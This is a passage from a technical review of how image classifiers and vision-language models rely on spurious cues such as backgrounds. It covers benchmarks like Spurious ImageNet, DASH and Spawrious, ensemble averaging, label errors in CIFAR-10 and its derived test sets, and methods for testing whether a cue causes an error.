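The measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. For each class, it compares the probability $p_k$ that a classifier gives to real test images of the class, $x^+$, with the probability it gives to pictures of the cue alone, $x^-$:

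$$\text{AUC}_k = P\big(p_k(x^+) > p_k(x^-)\big)$$

with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means that every real image receives a higher probability than every cue picture, and 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell them apart. Since the object is absent from all the cue pictures, a classifier that recognised objects reliably should come close to 1.

The table below gives the average AUC over the 100 classes. ImageNet-1k is the usual training set with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k is a larger one with about 21,000. The middle column is for models trained first on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k.

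| Model | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| BEiT-L | – | 0.921 | 0.940 |
| Swin-L | – | 0.898 | 0.820 |

Training first on the larger ImageNet-21k raised the AUC of all three models that could be compared directly. One likely reason is that some of the cues, such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, are separate classes in ImageNet-21k. A network that has to distinguish "flag" from "flagpole" can no longer treat every flag as evidence for a flagpole. Most models lost part of this gain when they were fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes, but the Swin models improved.

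Other kinds of pre-training gave similar results. A large CLIP model, pre-trained on two billion captioned images and then trained on ImageNet-1k, reached an AUC of 0.912, and the very large EVA model reached 0.919. Among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, the best was VOLO-D5 with 0.882, and the adversarially robust network used for the search scored 0.630. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had higher AUCs, with some exceptions. For example, a 101-layer ResNet was more accurate on ImageNet than a 50-layer one, but its AUC was 0.748, compared with 0.851 for the smaller network.

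Individual classes can differ greatly from these averages. Even after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, the AUC for classes such as "flagpole" and "bakery" could be as low as 0.5. A model can also have a high AUC for a class and still make many errors, because AUC only compares probabilities. ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but classified more than 70 percent of the pictures of handwriting without a quill as "quill". Every picture of hockey players without a visible puck was classified as "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck looks like, because the puck is tiny or invisible in many training pictures.

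Each test picture had to fool at least two classifiers to be included, so the scores can rank models but can't show how often feeders or graffiti cause errors in everyday use. The scores are also somewhat biased against the four classifiers used to select the pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues use the same breakdown of the logit to remove a spurious component's positive contribution, a correction they call SpuFix.

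### Small objects and distant backgrounds

Spurious ImageNet removes the object entirely, whereas Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, made it smaller in steps. They cut out the rectangle around each ImageNet object, shrank it, and pasted it onto a background from which a program had removed the original object. In one example, a ConvNeXt model recognised a goldfish when the pasted rectangle was 112 pixels wide, but at 84 pixels it predicted "sea lion", the background's class.

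The table gives accuracies with the object in the centre. The vision transformer (ViT-B) had CLIP pre-training, and both models then trained on ImageNet.

| Object's share of the picture | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background | ViT-B, own background | ViT-B, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% | 71.3% | 46.4% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% | 63.7% | 28.6% |
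| 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% | 44.8% | 7.2% |

Shrinking an object also removes detail, so accuracy falls even on the object's own background, but it falls much further on a random one. A random background lowers the transformer's accuracy by 25 points for the largest objects and by 38 for the smallest. The transformer was trained on captions and is more accurate than the ResNet on ordinary pictures, but it did no better than the ResNet when the background was wrong. Objects in ImageNet fill about half of the picture on average, and the objects in this test were smaller, so the results describe difficult pictures.

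Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on 953,862 pictures, made by pasting objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 260 backgrounds. They ranked the object-background pairs by the distance between the object's class and the background's original class. They treated two classes as close if the last-layer weights that ten classifiers had learned for them were similar.

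Every model, including CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew, losing 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairs. The average drop was 14.5 points, and about 10 points remained after the researchers allowed for the position and size of the objects and for differences in difficulty between individual objects and backgrounds.

A drop of this kind could arise because a distant background no longer supports the right class, or because it supports a wrong one. To look for competition between the right and wrong classes, Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer, which processes each image in small patches, and estimated which class each patch supported. As the background became more distant, more patches supported classes related to it. Patches supporting the object's class prevailed in the last layer when the model answered correctly, but not when it answered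 wrongly.

Most of the drop came from pictures in which few patches favoured the object, which corresponds to a weak core feature. In a separate group of errors, many patches favoured the right class, and that class was almost always among the model's five most probable answers, typically in second place. In those cases the model's internal values represented the object, and the error arose when the model combined the evidence from different patches.

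Natural scenes caused most of the interference. Accuracy rose with distance for some backgrounds, more often man-made ones such as rooms and streets. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations about the object. If so, the sea, sky and grass backgrounds in the CIFAR-10 errors are the kind most likely to mislead.

### Vision-language models

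A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. It has no fixed list of classes, but a cue can still lead it to report an object that is not there. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched for such errors for 380 kinds of object by asking models whether they could see the object in a picture. A "yes" counted as an error if the object was absent.

They found candidate pictures in two ways. In one, a language model wrote 50 descriptions per object of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In the other, they adjusted the inputs $C$ of an image generator to produce a misleading picture $q(C)$ by minimising

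$$-\log p_{\text{VLM}}\big(\text{"Yes"} \mid q(C)\big) - \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object} \mid q(C))\big)$$

The first term is small when the vision-language model is likely to output "yes". The second is small when a separate object detector detects no such object, which keeps the generator from drawing the object.

Augustin and colleagues used the descriptions and generated pictures to retrieve real photographs from a web collection of several billion. They kept a photograph if the model answered "yes" and the detector did not find the object. They then checked similar photographs for the same error and grouped those that also caused it. This produced about 950,000 photographs in more than 19,000 groups for three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT.

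Some of the cues match those of ImageNet classifiers. PaliGemma wrongly detected a fireboat in images with a water cannon, a cello in images with sheet music, and a ptarmigan (a mountain bird) in images of a bare mountainside. Other cues would be hard to guess, such as beads for a leopard. The generated pictures led to about twice as many groups for PaliGemma as the written descriptions did, so a list of plausible cues made in advance would have missed many of them. The errors also occurred in seven other models, including Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters.

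The search was designed to find failures, so its totals do not give an error rate, and the detector that replaced human checks may sometimes have missed an object. *SpurLens* (2025) compares pictures with and without the cues. For each object, it ranks possible cues by their effect on a model's answers, then measures how often the model reports the object when it is absent. Averaged over the objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, false reports were at least 5 times as frequent in pictures with strong cues for every model tested. For ImageNet objects, they were at least 18 times as frequent, and one of the examples is again a feeder. These ratios do not show how common the errors are, since a rise from 0.1 to 1.8 percent and a rise from 2 to 36 percent are both eighteenfold.

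PaliGemma, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL date from 2024. The results show that models of that generation still made the error after training on very large collections of pictures and text. These results can't be used to estimate how often the strongest models of 2026 make it.

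## Divided predictions when only shared cues are left

Suppose a test picture shows a small grey deer on a white background, with its legs and antlers barely visible. In the earlier invented example, a white background added 2 to the logits of "car", "ship", "bird" and "deer". Across ten networks with different random starts, each of these four contributions might range from 1.5 to 2.5. If the object contributed nothing, each network would predict the class with the largest contribution from the background, and about a quarter of the networks would predict each of the four classes.

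In the sea example, every network predicted "ship", and further training made them all more confident. For the deer, the networks become more confident of different classes as their weights grow. The averaged prediction stays spread over four classes with an entropy near $\ln 4 = 1.39$, so the confusion score stays high.

### What the high-score images look like

Şimşek and colleagues displayed the images with the highest confusion scores in each class from all four test sets. These high-scoring images include grey-scale pictures, objects on white backgrounds, objects in unusual colours for their class, and objects without their typical parts, such as planes with no wings or tail. The images with the lowest scores usually show those parts clearly, such as the wheels of a car, the deck and mast of a ship, or the beak and claws of a bird. This is only a tendency, since both kinds of spurious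 cue occur at all score levels.

The paper explains the high scores by elimination. If a picture contained a simple core feature or a class-specific cue that every network learns, the networks would agree. They disagree, so the picture must lack both, which leaves missing features and shared cues as the only explanations. This argument does not cover pictures with two strong cues that point to different classes, where the networks may disagree because they weight the cues differently.

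Unusual colours are also not always shared cues. A colour that is rare for frogs but common for cars, birds and ships is a shared cue because it correlates with several labels. If a colour is rare in every class, it has no such correlation, and the image just lacks the colour that would have helped to classify it.

The researchers selected these high-score pictures by score alone, so the networks may have classified some of them correctly. For the low-score group, they had selected only misclassified pictures. Their description therefore applies to high-score images in general, and applying it to high-score errors is an inference.

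### Does the shared cue cause the error?

High-score pictures can contain shared cues without those cues causing the errors, as the invented logits show. As before, a faint core feature adds 1 to the correct class's logit, and a white background adds 2 to the logit of each of its four classes. A neutral background adds nothing.

| Picture | Probability of the correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class |
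|---|---|---|
| Faint dog, neutral background | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Faint dog, white background | 0.07 | 0.20 (four classes) |
| Dog with no visible features, neutral background | 0.10 | 0.10 (nine classes) |
| Dog with no visible features, white background | 0.03 | 0.21 (four classes) |
| Faint deer, white background | 0.42 | 0.15 (three classes) |

For the faint dog, the white background causes the error, because "dog" would get the highest probability if the same dog were on a neutral background. If the dog has no visible features, the prediction is a guess on either background, and white mainly changes which wrong classes are likely. For the faint deer, white favours "deer" along with three other classes, and "deer" still has the highest probability.

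Missing features alone could therefore make the networks disagree. Researchers could test whether white backgrounds cause errors by putting the same objects on neutral backgrounds and counting how many answers become correct. They could also check whether wrong answers on white backgrounds are mostly "car", "ship", "bird" and "deer". Şimşek and colleagues relied on visual inspection and ran no such experiment, so their evidence supports the claim about missing features better than the claim about white backgrounds.

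They also compared ResNet-18 with LeNet, a small convolutional network, and with feedforward networks, which have no convolutional layers. Convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole image, which helps the network recognise objects in different positions. The three designs' error rates differed less on high-score images than on low-score ones. This suggests that high-score images contain few features that a better design could use, but the result would be equally likely with or without shared cues.

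### When averaging corrects the error

Chance errors can cancel out when many networks vote. Suppose each network has a 40 percent chance of classifying a certain picture correctly, independently of the others. If the remaining 60 percent is split evenly between two wrong classes, the correct class gets 40 of every hundred votes on average, and each wrong class gets 30. If one wrong class instead gets 50 percent and the other gets 10, the correct class comes second on average. The table shows how often the vote is right, with ties broken at random.

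| Each network's answers | One network | Ten networks | A hundred networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% correct, 30% and 30% wrong | 40% | 50% | about 80% |
| 40% correct, 50% and 10% wrong | 40% | 37% | about 15% |

As the ensemble grows, the vote becomes almost certainly right in the first case and almost certainly wrong in the second. So the accuracy of a single network doesn't determine whether a vote will help. With only ten networks, the ensemble size in the 2022 study, the improvement in the first case is still modest.

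Averaging probabilities works like voting but gives confident networks more influence. In the earlier example of a grey deer, three networks answered "bird", "deer" and "car", so a vote would have ended in a three-way tie. Averaging put "deer" slightly ahead of "bird", at 0.30 to 0.27.

Averaging over many networks helps classify the deer because its class is one of the four that share the white background. Even a faint core feature gives that class a small lead on average, and averaging removes the chance differences that hide this lead. Averaging doesn't help with a faint dog, because it brings the four wrong classes closer to 0.20 each while "dog" stays near 0.07.

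Şimşek and colleagues proposed that averaging helps specifically on images with shared cues. Their ResNet-18 results fit this idea, since most of the gain came from high-score images. But LeNet improved on both low-score and high-score images, and the feedforward networks improved mostly on low-score images. Averaging can evidently also correct mistakes on images with clear features when a weak architecture learns those features unreliably.

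### Seventy LeNets

In a separate test, Şimşek and colleagues used the labels to divide the images by difficulty. They trained 70 LeNets, ten for each of seven widths, and counted how many classified each image correctly. They called an image "easy" if more than two thirds of the networks were right, "hard" if fewer than one third were, and "medium" otherwise.

| Test set | Easy | Medium | Hard |
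|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.605 | 0.210 | 0.185 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.413 | 0.266 | 0.320 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.403 | 0.248 | 0.350 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.570 together with medium | | 0.430 |

The hard share is nearly twice as large in CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 as in CIFAR-10, and more than twice as large in CINIC-10. The medium share grows much less.

Averaging the predictions raised accuracy on easy images to almost 100 percent, even for LeNets of the original width. The gain was larger on medium images, which the researchers tentatively attribute to shared cues. On hard images, averaging lowered accuracy, because most networks were wrong and outweighed the few that were right.

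These results follow partly from how the groups were made. The networks that defined the groups also supplied the predictions, so a majority vote of all 70 must be right on every easy image. Both 40 percent cases in the voting table would count as medium. The gain on medium images indicates that the first case, with no leading wrong class, was more common among them.

Şimşek and colleagues also call the hard images ambiguous, since accuracy on them is close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. But these images were selected for low accuracy, which can have other causes. Every network gives the same wrong answer on some of them, such as a plane over the sea, while on others the answers vary. If the networks were guessing evenly among ten classes, a vote would also be right about 10 percent of the time. Averaging lowered accuracy instead, which suggests that one wrong class was the most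 common prediction on many hard images.

### Networks that rely on different spurious cues

Networks can also disagree because they rely on different class-specific cues. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a brown dog on grass. In the training pictures, camels are brown and stand on sand, cows have spotted fur and stand on grass, and dogs are black and indoors. One network uses shape and background and gives logits of 0.4 to "dog", 0.6 to "cow" and 0 to "camel". Another uses shape and fur and gives 0.4 to "dog", 0 to "cow" and 0.6 to "camel". Both networks misclassify the picture, but averaging their logits gives the correct class, "dog", the highest score, with 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others.

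Their theorem makes this precise for three classes. In training, every spurious feature points to the correct class. In a test picture, each one has probability $p$ of pointing to a class drawn at random from all three, so it points to each wrong class with probability $p/3$. Each feature a network uses adds 1 to the logit of the class it points to.

Take a network that uses two core and three spurious features. The correct class always gets at least 2. The network is wrong if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which has a probability of $2(p/3)^3$. If two point to one wrong class and the third to the other, which has a probability of $6(p/3)^3$, there is a tie and the network is wrong half the time. The error rate is therefore

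$$2\left(\tfrac{p}{3}\right)^3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6\left(\tfrac{p}{3}\right)^3 = \frac{5p^3}{27}$$

(The paper prints $p^3/9$, which gives 8.1 percent at $p = 0.9$. Its own simulation found 13.4 percent errors, close to the 13.5 percent from $5p^3/27$.) If a second network uses two other core features and three other spurious ones, the error rate of the average is

$$\frac{2p^5}{81} + \frac{17p^6}{729},$$

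or 2.7 percent at $p = 0.9$. At least five of the six spurious features must now agree on a wrong class to outvote the core features, or four of them to produce a tie, and both are unlikely.

The general version covers networks that use $n_v$ core and $n_s$ spurious features each. Accuracy is an increasing function of

$$t = \frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

For the average of two such networks, the paper's formula simplifies to $t\sqrt{2/(1+r)}$, where $r$ is the fraction of spurious features that both use. Averaging therefore increases $t$ by a factor of 1.41 if the networks have no spurious features in common, and leaves it unchanged if they use exactly the same ones. The proof assumes unlimited training data, little noise and features that don't overlap in the input.

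Lin and colleagues tested the prediction on pictures of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of each patch matched the digit perfectly. In a second version, all the patches in a picture had the same colour, so there was only one spurious cue. The table gives test accuracies.

| $p$ | 32 cues, one network | 32 cues, two networks | 32 cues, 16 networks | One cue, one network | One cue, 16 networks |
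|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.7% | 78.9% | 86.8% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| 0.8 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 64.9% | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| 0.9 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 34.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

Averaging helped only when there were many cues, because different networks then relied on different patches. The cues were class-specific, since each colour was tied to a single digit. Divided predictions are therefore not proof of a shared cue, and averaging can correct errors caused by class-specific cues, provided the networks don't all depend on the same cue.

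The same paper examined larger models by averaging the weights of two networks instead of their predictions. On five altered versions of ImageNet, CLIP scored 58.1 percent on average before fine-tuning on ImageNet and 53.8 percent after, while the model with averaged weights scored 63.0 percent. It was right on many pictures that both of the others misclassified. The fine-tuned model's overconfidence limited the gain. On one test set, it was right on 37 percent of the pictures but had an average confidence above 70 percent, so its mistakes could outweigh the original model's correct answers.

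According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to end up with similar solutions, which leaves too little diversity for averaging to help much. In the formula above, $r$ would then be close to 1.

### How many backgrounds make a cue unreliable

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, varied how easily a network could learn the spurious cue. Hidayat placed black digits on CIFAR-10 pictures. In training, each digit had its own $N$ backgrounds, so a network could classify every training picture by memorising backgrounds, but this became harder as $N$ grew. The test pictures used the same sets of backgrounds, shuffled to other digits.

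With eight backgrounds per digit, a single LeNet trained to minimise squared error classified 71.3 percent of the test pictures correctly, and averaging eight such networks raised this to 88.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the gain: 8 to 27 points). The share of answers that matched the background's usual digit fell from 26.9 to 16.3 percent. Because 16.3 percent is higher than the ensemble's error rate of 11.6 percent, some of these matching answers must have been correct, which means the shuffle left some digits on their usual backgrounds.

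With four backgrounds per digit, averaging raised accuracy only from 37.5 to 42.1 percent, because most networks depended on the backgrounds. With 32 or more, single networks already scored above 91 percent, so averaging could add little. Averaging helped most between these two numbers, where some networks learned the cue for a given picture and others did not.

The large gain also depended on the squared-error loss. With cross-entropy, the more common loss for classifiers, the largest gain at any $N$ was 5.3 points. There was no gain at eight backgrounds per digit, where the reported differences imply accuracies of about 38 percent for one network and 37 percent for eight. At $N = 16$, a single larger network was also 25 points more accurate than a pair of smaller ones with nearly the same total number of weights. Real backgrounds rarely identify a class perfectly, so these figures are better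 evidence of when averaging can work than of how much it would improve a CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Shared cues that exclude the correct class

With the faint dog on white, a shared cue counted against the correct class. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding 2 to the logits of four classes has the same effect as subtracting 2 from those of the other six. A white background can therefore make "dog" improbable even though it can't identify any one class.

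The many-to-many versions of Spawrious, the synthetic data set of dog breeds, contain an extreme form of this exclusion. In these versions, two pairs of breeds exchange backgrounds between training and testing. Suppose a network uses the background to choose the pair and the animal's shape to choose the breed within it. The network classifies every training picture correctly without learning to distinguish breeds from different pairs. On the test pictures, it always chooses the wrong pair, so its accuracy is 0 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

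Lynch and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious cues. With each method, they trained on two sets of images that differed in how breeds were linked to backgrounds. GroupDRO minimises the loss on whichever set has the higher loss. IRM favours features for which the same final classifier is best on both sets. CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE penalise differences between the network's internal features on the two sets, measured in different ways. The table gives test accuracies for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

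| Method | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| GroupDRO | 80.6% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
| IRM | 75.5% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 76.2% | 67.8% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | 89.7% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| CausIRL | 89.3% | 78.6% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% |
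| MMD-AAE | 78.8% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 59.4% | 54.4% |

All the methods scored 98 to 99 percent on pictures with the training backgrounds, so the drops in the table come from the new combinations of breed and background. On the medium and hard many-to-many versions, every method dropped by about 30 points or more. A background that fits two breeds equally well can evidently reduce accuracy a great deal when the correct breed is not one of them.

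The ranking of the methods is less certain. MMD-AAE had the best average with the smaller ResNet-18 but only matched ordinary training with ResNet-50. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reprints the ResNet-50 results but lists CausIRL at 71.4 percent on the hard many-to-many version, about 2.4 points higher than in the Spawrious paper. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one such benchmark can do poorly on another.

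The individual mistakes also fit the background explanation. In the hard one-to-one version, the most common mistake was confusing dachshunds with Labradors. The test images showed dachshunds in snow, the usual background for Labradors in training. For the many-to-many case, Lynch and colleagues show a bulldog in snow that the network labelled "Labrador". Their caption places this example in the hard version, but according to their list of backgrounds it belongs in the easy one, where Labradors and corgis share snow and beaches.

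For such a bulldog, several networks could all rule out the correct breed and still disagree about whether to choose "Labrador" or "corgi". An even split between the two has an entropy of 0.69. On CIFAR-10 and its successors, a confusion score of 0.69 would be above the mean of all four test sets, so the picture would count as one on which the networks disagree, even though they all wrongly rule out "bulldog".

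## Telling cue errors from wrong labels and other causes

When ten networks all predict the same class and it differs from the label, either the prediction or the label may be wrong. The errors with the lowest confusion scores in the study by Şimşek and colleagues include both planes over the sea that the networks classified as ships and cars wrongly labeled "truck". The score can't separate the two kinds of error because a clear car is about as easy to learn as a sea background, so the entropy falls early and stays low for both. The researchers write that telling them apart requires understanding the context or inspecting the images by hand.

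In other pictures, the object may belong to none of the ten classes, or it may be too small and blurred for anyone to name.

### Asking people to label the picture again

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the labels of ten well-known datasets. To avoid showing people every image, they first let a network pick out the suspicious ones:

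1. Obtain predictions for each test image from a network that has not trained on that image.
2. For each class $j$, compute a threshold $t_j$, the average probability of $j$ over all images labelled $j$.
3. Count an image labelled $i$ as a probable $j$ if its probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. If several classes pass, use the most probable one.
4. Convert the counts into an estimate of the share $\rho$ of wrong labels.
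5. Flag the $\rho n$ images, out of $n$, with the lowest value of $p_i(x) - \max_{j \neq i} p_j(x)$, where $i$ is the recorded label.
6. Show each flagged image to five paid workers, next to clear examples of the recorded class and the network's class. Ask whether they see the first class, the second, both or neither.

The network flagged 275 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. At least three of the five workers supported the recorded label for 221 of these. The other 54, or 0.54 percent of the test set, counted as label errors. A majority chose the network's class for 18 of them and neither class for 4. The remaining 32 had no majority for any answer.

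If a network gives a plane over the sea a probability of 0.97 for "ship" and 0.03 for "plane", the difference in step 5 is −0.94. It would be just as low for a real ship with the label "plane", so the algorithm can't distinguish a cue error from a label error, and the workers had to. They sided with the label for 221 of the flagged images (80 percent), so even when a network's prediction strongly contradicted the label, the network was usually wrong.

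The networks in the 2022 study misclassified about 1,700 CIFAR-10 test images, and these 54 mislabeled images could account for at most about 3 percent of those errors. Their share of the low-score errors may be much larger, because those errors include clear images of cars labeled "truck". They also matter more for the best models, since an error rate of 0.5 percent is only 50 images.

The figure of 54 is a lower bound because nobody checked the other 9,725 images. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues also had experts review a sample of unflagged images, and the experts found label problems in 16 percent. CIFAR-10 has far fewer classes and probably a much lower rate. But if only 1 percent of its unflagged labels were wrong, the total would be about 150.

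Label errors can also hide a network's mistakes. Thirteen CIFAR-10 networks classified the 18 images for which workers had agreed on a new label. GoogLeNet gave the original, wrong label for 10 images and the corrected label for 7, while VGG-11 gave the wrong label for 5 and the corrected label for 12. GoogLeNet therefore scores higher than VGG-11 on these images when the original labels are used. Eighteen images are weak evidence about which designs are more prone to this problem. On the 1,428 corrected images from ImageNet, though, the networks that agreed most often with the original labels also tended to be less accurate on the corrected labels.

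### How clear the pictures are to people

A label from five workers is less reliable if the picture is hard to see. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) created the CIFAR-10H dataset by collecting a distribution of human answers for every CIFAR-10 test image. Each of 2,571 participants sorted 200 images, 20 from each class, without a time limit. The researchers inserted an obvious image after every 20 and removed 14 people who got too many of these wrong, which left 511,400 answers, about 51 per image.

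Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree, but people's answers still mostly match the recorded labels. *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks* describes the participants as generally accurate. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that label uncertainty, which is higher when people's answers depart from the recorded label, is low (below 0.1) for more than 80 percent of the images.

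The same paper found that as classifiers became more accurate, the images they still misclassified were, on average, ones that people were less certain how to label. A weak network therefore makes many mistakes on images that people find clear, while bad or doubtful labels account for a larger share of a strong network's mistakes.

People do much worse without such careful screening. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N, which has three new labels for each of the 50,000 training images. A single annotator's label differed from the recorded one for 17 to 18 percent of the images. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that the annotators were 81.9 to 82.8 percent accurate on 10,000 of these images, close to the 83 percent accuracy of the 2022 networks on the test set.

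CIFAR-10N also gives some evidence of label errors in the training set. All three annotators agreed on 60.27 percent of the images. On the other 39.73 percent, at least one annotator's label must differ from the recorded one, because the annotators disagreed. At least one label differs on 40.21 percent of all images, so on the additional 0.48 percent, about 240 images, all three annotators must have chosen the same class, and it was not the recorded one.

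Many of these 240 labels may be wrong, but chance could produce a similar number. If three annotators are each independently wrong on 17.7 percent of images, and always choose the same wrong class for a given image when they are wrong, all three would agree on a wrong class for 0.55 percent of images.

Human mistakes also resemble the errors that cues cause. According to *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024), CIFAR-10N annotators often labeled a closely related group of deer pictures "horse", and horses are the nearest other class in CLIP's features. *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks* found that people and networks confuse classes in qualitatively similar ways. A dark shape on water may well look like a ship to a person for the same reason it does to a network, so people who confirm the network's answer may be relying on the same cue.

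The answer options can also mislead people. For an ImageNet picture labelled "tick", the network predicted "scorpion" and the workers accepted it, but the animal was a camel spider, which is neither. Northcutt and colleagues found that experts, who spent 67 seconds on each image compared with the workers' 5, chose "neither" more often.

### Labels in the derived test sets

The evidence about labels in CIFAR-10.1 is indirect. Şimşek and colleagues found that, of the three OOD sets, CIFAR-10.1 had the lowest error rates on images with low confusion scores and CINIC-10 had the highest. They take this as a sign that CIFAR-10.1 has few wrong labels and few misleading cues, but we can't tell from the error rate alone how much each contributes.

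For CIFAR-10.2, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023), in *Deephys*, looked inside a trained network. Deephys is a program that displays the images to which each unit of a network responds most strongly, in the original dataset and in a shifted one. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 with an additional layer of 50 units on CIFAR-10. For each unit, they computed the average response to each of the ten classes and compared the order of the classes in the two datasets:

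$$\text{spurious score} = 1 - |\rho|$$

$\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is the same. The units responded to nearly the same classes and features in both datasets. But the researchers saw many more mislabelled and difficult images in CIFAR-10.2 when they looked at misclassified images, using planes and dogs as examples. They concluded that these mislabelled and difficult images explain why accuracy is about 10 percent lower, but they didn't report how many there were.

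Spurious cues can cause errors even when the spurious score is low. Suppose a unit responds to the sea, with an average response of 5 for ships, 0.4 for planes and less for every other class. If three times as many planes in the new set are over water, the average for planes rises to about 1.2. The order of the classes stays the same, so the score is 0, although the number of misleading pictures has tripled. The score is also 0 if the order is completely reversed, because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation.

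CINIC-10 takes its labels from whole ImageNet categories. Darlow and colleagues give no rate of wrong labels, although they noticed cows and goats in the deer class. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the ImageNet validation set and report that its label problems carry over to test sets derived from it. ImageNet's error rate doesn't apply directly to CINIC-10, however, because mistaking one dog breed for another is an error in ImageNet but not in CINIC-10, where both count as "dog".

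Benchmark results from Darlow and colleagues give a rough upper limit on random label errors. The best network trained on CINIC-10 itself had a test error of 8.55 percent. Even if all of its mistakes were on the 70,000 ImageNet pictures, it misclassified only 11 percent of those pictures. A network's prediction will rarely match a random wrong label, so random label errors can't be much more common than 11 percent, and they can't explain most of the 43 percent of CINIC-10 images that the 2022 networks misclassified.

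This limit does not cover systematic errors, because a network can learn to classify goats as deer if they are labeled that way in the training set. Whether such a label is wrong also depends on the purpose of the test. Peterson and colleagues deliberately used ibex and gazelles as "deer" in a test set meant to be far from CIFAR-10. Volkov and colleagues argue that annotating a large dataset once is not enough, because problems with class definitions become apparent only during annotation.

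An image can also show two classes but have only one label. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of error, a missing label. This error seems to be rare in CIFAR-10, since "both" was not the workers' majority choice for any of the 54 images.

### Changing the suspected cue

Relabelling tests the label but does not show why a network gave its answer. For that, a researcher can change one property of the picture and leave the rest alone. With a plane over the sea, the test would go as follows:

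1. Cut out the plane and paste it onto another picture of the sea.
2. Paste the same cut-out onto several backgrounds that don't favour either class.
3. Compute the ship logit minus the plane logit, $m = z_{\text{ship}} - z_{\text{plane}}$, for each version and each network.
4. Subtract the average of $m$ on the neutral backgrounds from its value on the new sea.

The new sea is a control for cutting and pasting, which can itself change a prediction. Both versions are cut and pasted, so most of that effect cancels out. With the invented logits from earlier for a faint plane, $m$ is 3 − 1 = 2 on the sea and 0 − 1 = −1 on a neutral background, so the estimated effect of the sea is 2 − (−1) = 3.

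The networks' answer would change from "ship" to "plane", but they would give "plane" a probability of only 0.23, since the plane is still faint. If the picture showed a clear ship mislabeled "plane", the ship's core features would add 5 to the "ship" logit, and the networks would still answer "ship" on a neutral background, with a probability of 0.94.

Nagarajan and colleagues added line patterns to CIFAR-10 images, so the cue is known exactly. Accuracy fell by 12 points when the patterns no longer matched the classes. For natural backgrounds, the clearest results come from Xiao and colleagues' background-swap experiment, which used larger images than CIFAR-10's.

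The same test applies to the bird with spread wings that networks misclassify as a plane. Replacing the background should correct the prediction if the blue sky caused the error, but not if the wings did.

Such edits are difficult in small pictures. An object in a 32 by 32 picture may cover only a few dozen pixels, and those on its edge mix its colour with the background's. The edited picture is also unlike anything in the training set, which can cause errors by itself, as it did with Xiao and colleagues' pasted objects and Nagarajan and colleagues' brighter line. No background is perfectly neutral either. Blue sky would favour "plane" and white would favour several classes, so using only one replacement could give a misleading result.

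### Tracing an answer to the training images

*Datamodels* (2022) describes a way to find out which training images affect a prediction. The researchers train many networks, each on a random half of the training set, and record how strongly each network favours the correct class of one test image. They then fit a linear formula that predicts this value from the training images in the half:

$$\text{predicted margin for test image } j = \sum_{i \in S} \theta_{ji}$$

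The margin is the logit of the recorded class minus the highest other logit, $S$ is the set of training images used, and $\theta_{ji}$ is the weight of training image $i$. Including image $i$ in training tends to help the network predict the recorded label if the weight is positive, and tends to hurt if it is negative.

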